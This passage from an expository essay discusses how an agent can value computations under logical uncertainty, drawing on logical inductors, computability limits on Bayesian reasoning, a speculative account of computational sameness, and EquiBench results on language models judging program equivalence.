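- If no program in the sequence halts, whether or not PA can prove this, the price on day $n$ of "the $n$th program halts within $f(n)$ steps" approaches 0, for every computable function $f$.

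Program E sorts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the inductor's probability that E sorts converges to 1. If PA proves the conjecture, it converges to 0. If the conjecture is true but PA can't prove it, the probability stays above 0 forever, though the probability that E sorts anything within any time limit we can compute in advance goes to 0. An agent that cares only about sorting that happens soon can then ignore E, but one that values the function itself will always give E some expected value.

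PA also proves that exactly one of D and E sorts, so the probabilities of "D sorts" and "E sorts" sum to 1 in the limit. If a fast procedure writes down infinitely many pairs like this, based on other conjectures, the two probabilities for the $n$th pair sum to nearly 1 on day $n$, even if neither is close to 0 or 1.

Programs that contradict their recogniser do not prevent the inductor from assigning probabilities. Let $K_n$ be the program that computes the inductor's price on day $n$ for "$K_n$ sorts", sorts its list if the price is below ½, and otherwise reverses it. The statement is then true if the price is clearly below ½ and false if it is clearly above ½. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for such statements the price on day $n$ converges to ½.

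### What no computable agent can learn

These results describe what happens as $n$ grows and guarantee nothing about any particular day. If all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 were replaced with zeros, it would still be a logical inductor. The algorithm is extremely slow, and no procedure can compute how long its prices take to become accurate. It also cannot focus on a chosen question, so an agent that has to choose between D and E today cannot direct it to work on Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as a theoretical model, not a practical tool.

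Any computable method would leave some of the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a computable procedure revised its probabilities daily so that, for every program $p$, its probability that $p$ sorts converged to 1 if $p$ sorts and to 0 if it does not. We could then decide whether $p$ sorts by using the magic box from the section on Rice's theorem, which answers every halting question. For each day in turn, we would ask the box whether the probability is above ½ on any later day, and whether it is ½ or less on any later day. The box can answer because each question is about whether a search through the later days ever stops. Since the probability converges to 0 or 1, one of the answers is eventually no, which would tell us whether $p$ sorts. But no method that uses the box can decide this for every program, so no such procedure exists.

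For clocked programs, a very simple procedure converges to the truth by assigning probability 1 to "this program sorts" until some test fails, and 0 from then on. But it assigns probability 1 without proof, and it may go on doing so for a faulty program for a very long time. A logical inductor instead keeps its probability below 1 in the limit unless there is a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 result of Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable method can at once avoid certainty without proof, approach certainty about every true generalisation as it is given more instances, and satisfy a weak form of coherence in the limit.

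Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* studies more generally which rules of probability a computable agent can follow. Its main theorem is that, on the kinds of spaces usual in probability theory, every computable probability measure is countably additive. For a clocked program, this means the probability that it sorts every list must equal the limit of the probabilities that it sorts the first $n$ lists. So if a computable agent's probabilities cover all infinite sequences of test results, and it is certain that the program passes each test, it must also be certain that the program passes all of them.

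A logical inductor seems to do this with the program that searches for PA proofs. For each list, the probability it assigns to "this program sorts this list" converges to 1, while its probability for "this program sorts every list" stays below 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem. The limiting probabilities are not computable, and they also allow for structures that satisfy PA's axioms but contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". In such a structure, the general statement can fail even though it holds for every ordinary list.

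Lopez-Wild also argues that real agents need not follow a rule that no computable agent can follow. If so, nobody can fault an agent for remaining unsure about some sorting programs. But the argument sets no limits on time or memory, so an agent counts as able to do anything it could do in $10^{300}$ steps.

### Sameness as information

Probabilities could also be used to define when two computations are the same. In the AI Alignment Forum post *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, TsviBT (2016) imagines a good predictor with limited resources that assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations. A computation $X$ is informative about $Y$ if learning the output of $X$ changes the predictor's probabilities for $Y$. Two parts of a program, or of two models of the world, are the same in this sense if each is informative about the other.

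If a list $l$ is too long for the predictor to sort, learning what A returns on $l$ would tell it what B returns, so A and B would do the same work on $l$. Their texts could be completely different, and one could be obfuscated, as long as the predictor could recognise the connection. It may be possible to tell what most programs mostly do without contradicting Rice's theorem, and TsviBT credits Sam Eisenstat with the thought that the theorem is in this sense "mostly false".

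The relation is a matter of degree, as one of the post's examples illustrates. Let $X$ and $Y$ be unrelated, difficult computations that each output one bit, and let $Z$ output 1 if exactly one of them outputs 1. The predictor at first assigns ½ to each output. Learning $Y$ doesn't help it predict $X$, but it can then predict $Z$ by spending all its effort on $X$, and its probability for the correct output of $Z$ might rise to 0.8. So $X$ and $Y$ are each informative about $Z$ but not about each other, which means that being informative is not an equivalence relation.

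TsviBT doubts that the proposal works. A predictor that can compute $Y$ has nothing left to learn about it, so even an exact copy of $Y$ is uninformative. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has the opposite problem, because an agent that knows every output must count every program as realised. Predictors may also disagree about which computations are informative. A predictor with more background knowledge needs more time to use it, and with that time it may be able to compute $Y$ directly.

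According to the post, using the idea to veto any computation that is informative about a simulated human has further problems. The overseer might simulate a suffering person while deciding whether to allow the computation. It would also miss minds unlike the human it uses for comparison.

### Language models as judges

A real agent could ask a language model whether two programs are equivalent and treat the answer as evidence. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories. Half the pairs in each category were equivalent, so guessing would score 50% on average. The models received both programs and a definition of equivalence, and had to answer yes or no without running any code.

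| How the equivalent programs differ | Language | Average score (%) | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | Python | 76.4 | 91.5 |
| Algorithm | Python | 67.3 | 84.2 |
| Algorithm and variable names | Python | 67.0 | 83.2 |
| Instructions rewritten by an automatic optimiser | x86-64 assembly | 65.8 | 84.5 |
| Loops and memory use reorganised for graphics processors | CUDA | 52.4 | 62.3 |
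| Code with no effect removed | C | 47.9 | 68.8 |

The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0%. The models did best on renamed variables, which account for most of the difference between A and C. They did worse when the algorithms differed, as they do in A and B. The last row resembles the problem with D, because the model has to work out whether a piece of code can ever affect what the program does. Four models were also tested with worked examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning, which changed their scores by less than three percentage points.

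The most common failure on heavily restructured code was to call equivalent programs different. On the CUDA pairs, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs, but 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. It also missed small changes that matter. It correctly judged one pair of CUDA programs equivalent, but gave the same answer after Li and colleagues deleted a command that makes parallel threads wait for one another. It identified the error only after a hint about the missing command.

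The labels may also contain mistakes. For example, Li and colleagues counted two contest solutions as equivalent if the contest's judge had accepted both, but the judge ran only a limited set of tests.

In the earlier example, using $r$ is worthwhile if it sorts with probability above 0.8. Suppose the agent starts with probability ½ that $r$ sorts, and o3-mini judges $r$ equivalent to A. If $r$ and A resemble the assembly pairs, where o3-mini accepted 69.5% of the equivalent pairs and 0.5% of the others, the probability rises to $0.695/(0.695+0.005) \approx 0.99$ and the agent should use $r$. If they resemble the CUDA pairs, the probability rises only to $0.275/(0.275+0.095) \approx 0.74$, and the agent should keep A or check further. The 0.5% comes from a single mistake in 200 pairs, so the true rate could be several times higher. The calculation also fails if someone chose $r$ to fool the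 model.

The newest of these models dates from January 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. But work from 2026 still treats their reliability across languages as an open question, as discussed in the section on program texts.

### Equal programs with unequal values

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. A and D then compute the same function, and an extensional valuation gives both the value 1. An agent that thinks the conjecture is true with probability 0.97 gives D an expected value of 0.97. Its estimates are not extensional, even though its valuation is, because they depend on what it has been able to work out about each program's text. The agent might pay up to 0.03 to run A instead of D, and someone with a proof of the conjecture could charge it for a swap that changes nothing it values.

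A logical inductor limits this loss. Garrabrant and colleagues define expected values for quantities that lie within fixed bounds, and their results imply that if a fast procedure writes down pairs $p_n$ and $q_n$ that PA proves equivalent, then

$$\mathbb{E}_n[V(p_n)] - \mathbb{E}_n[V(q_n)] \to 0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the expected value on day $n$ and $V$ is 1 for sorting programs and 0 for all others. The agent's estimates thus come to respect provable equivalences without waiting for the proofs. Where PA has no proof, the gap can be permanent, as it is between A and the single program that searches for PA proofs of 0 = 1.

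As with lists of valued texts, such mistakes are more serious for an agent that wants to prevent a computation. Suppose the agent thinks that an obfuscated painful program has only a 0.001 chance of being painful. If the pain would be as bad as a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 10, so the agent should refuse the program if running it is worth less than that. If running it is worth more, the agent should be willing to give up value of up to about 10 for a check that would determine whether the program is painful. An agent that relied on one-sided tests would refuse the program.
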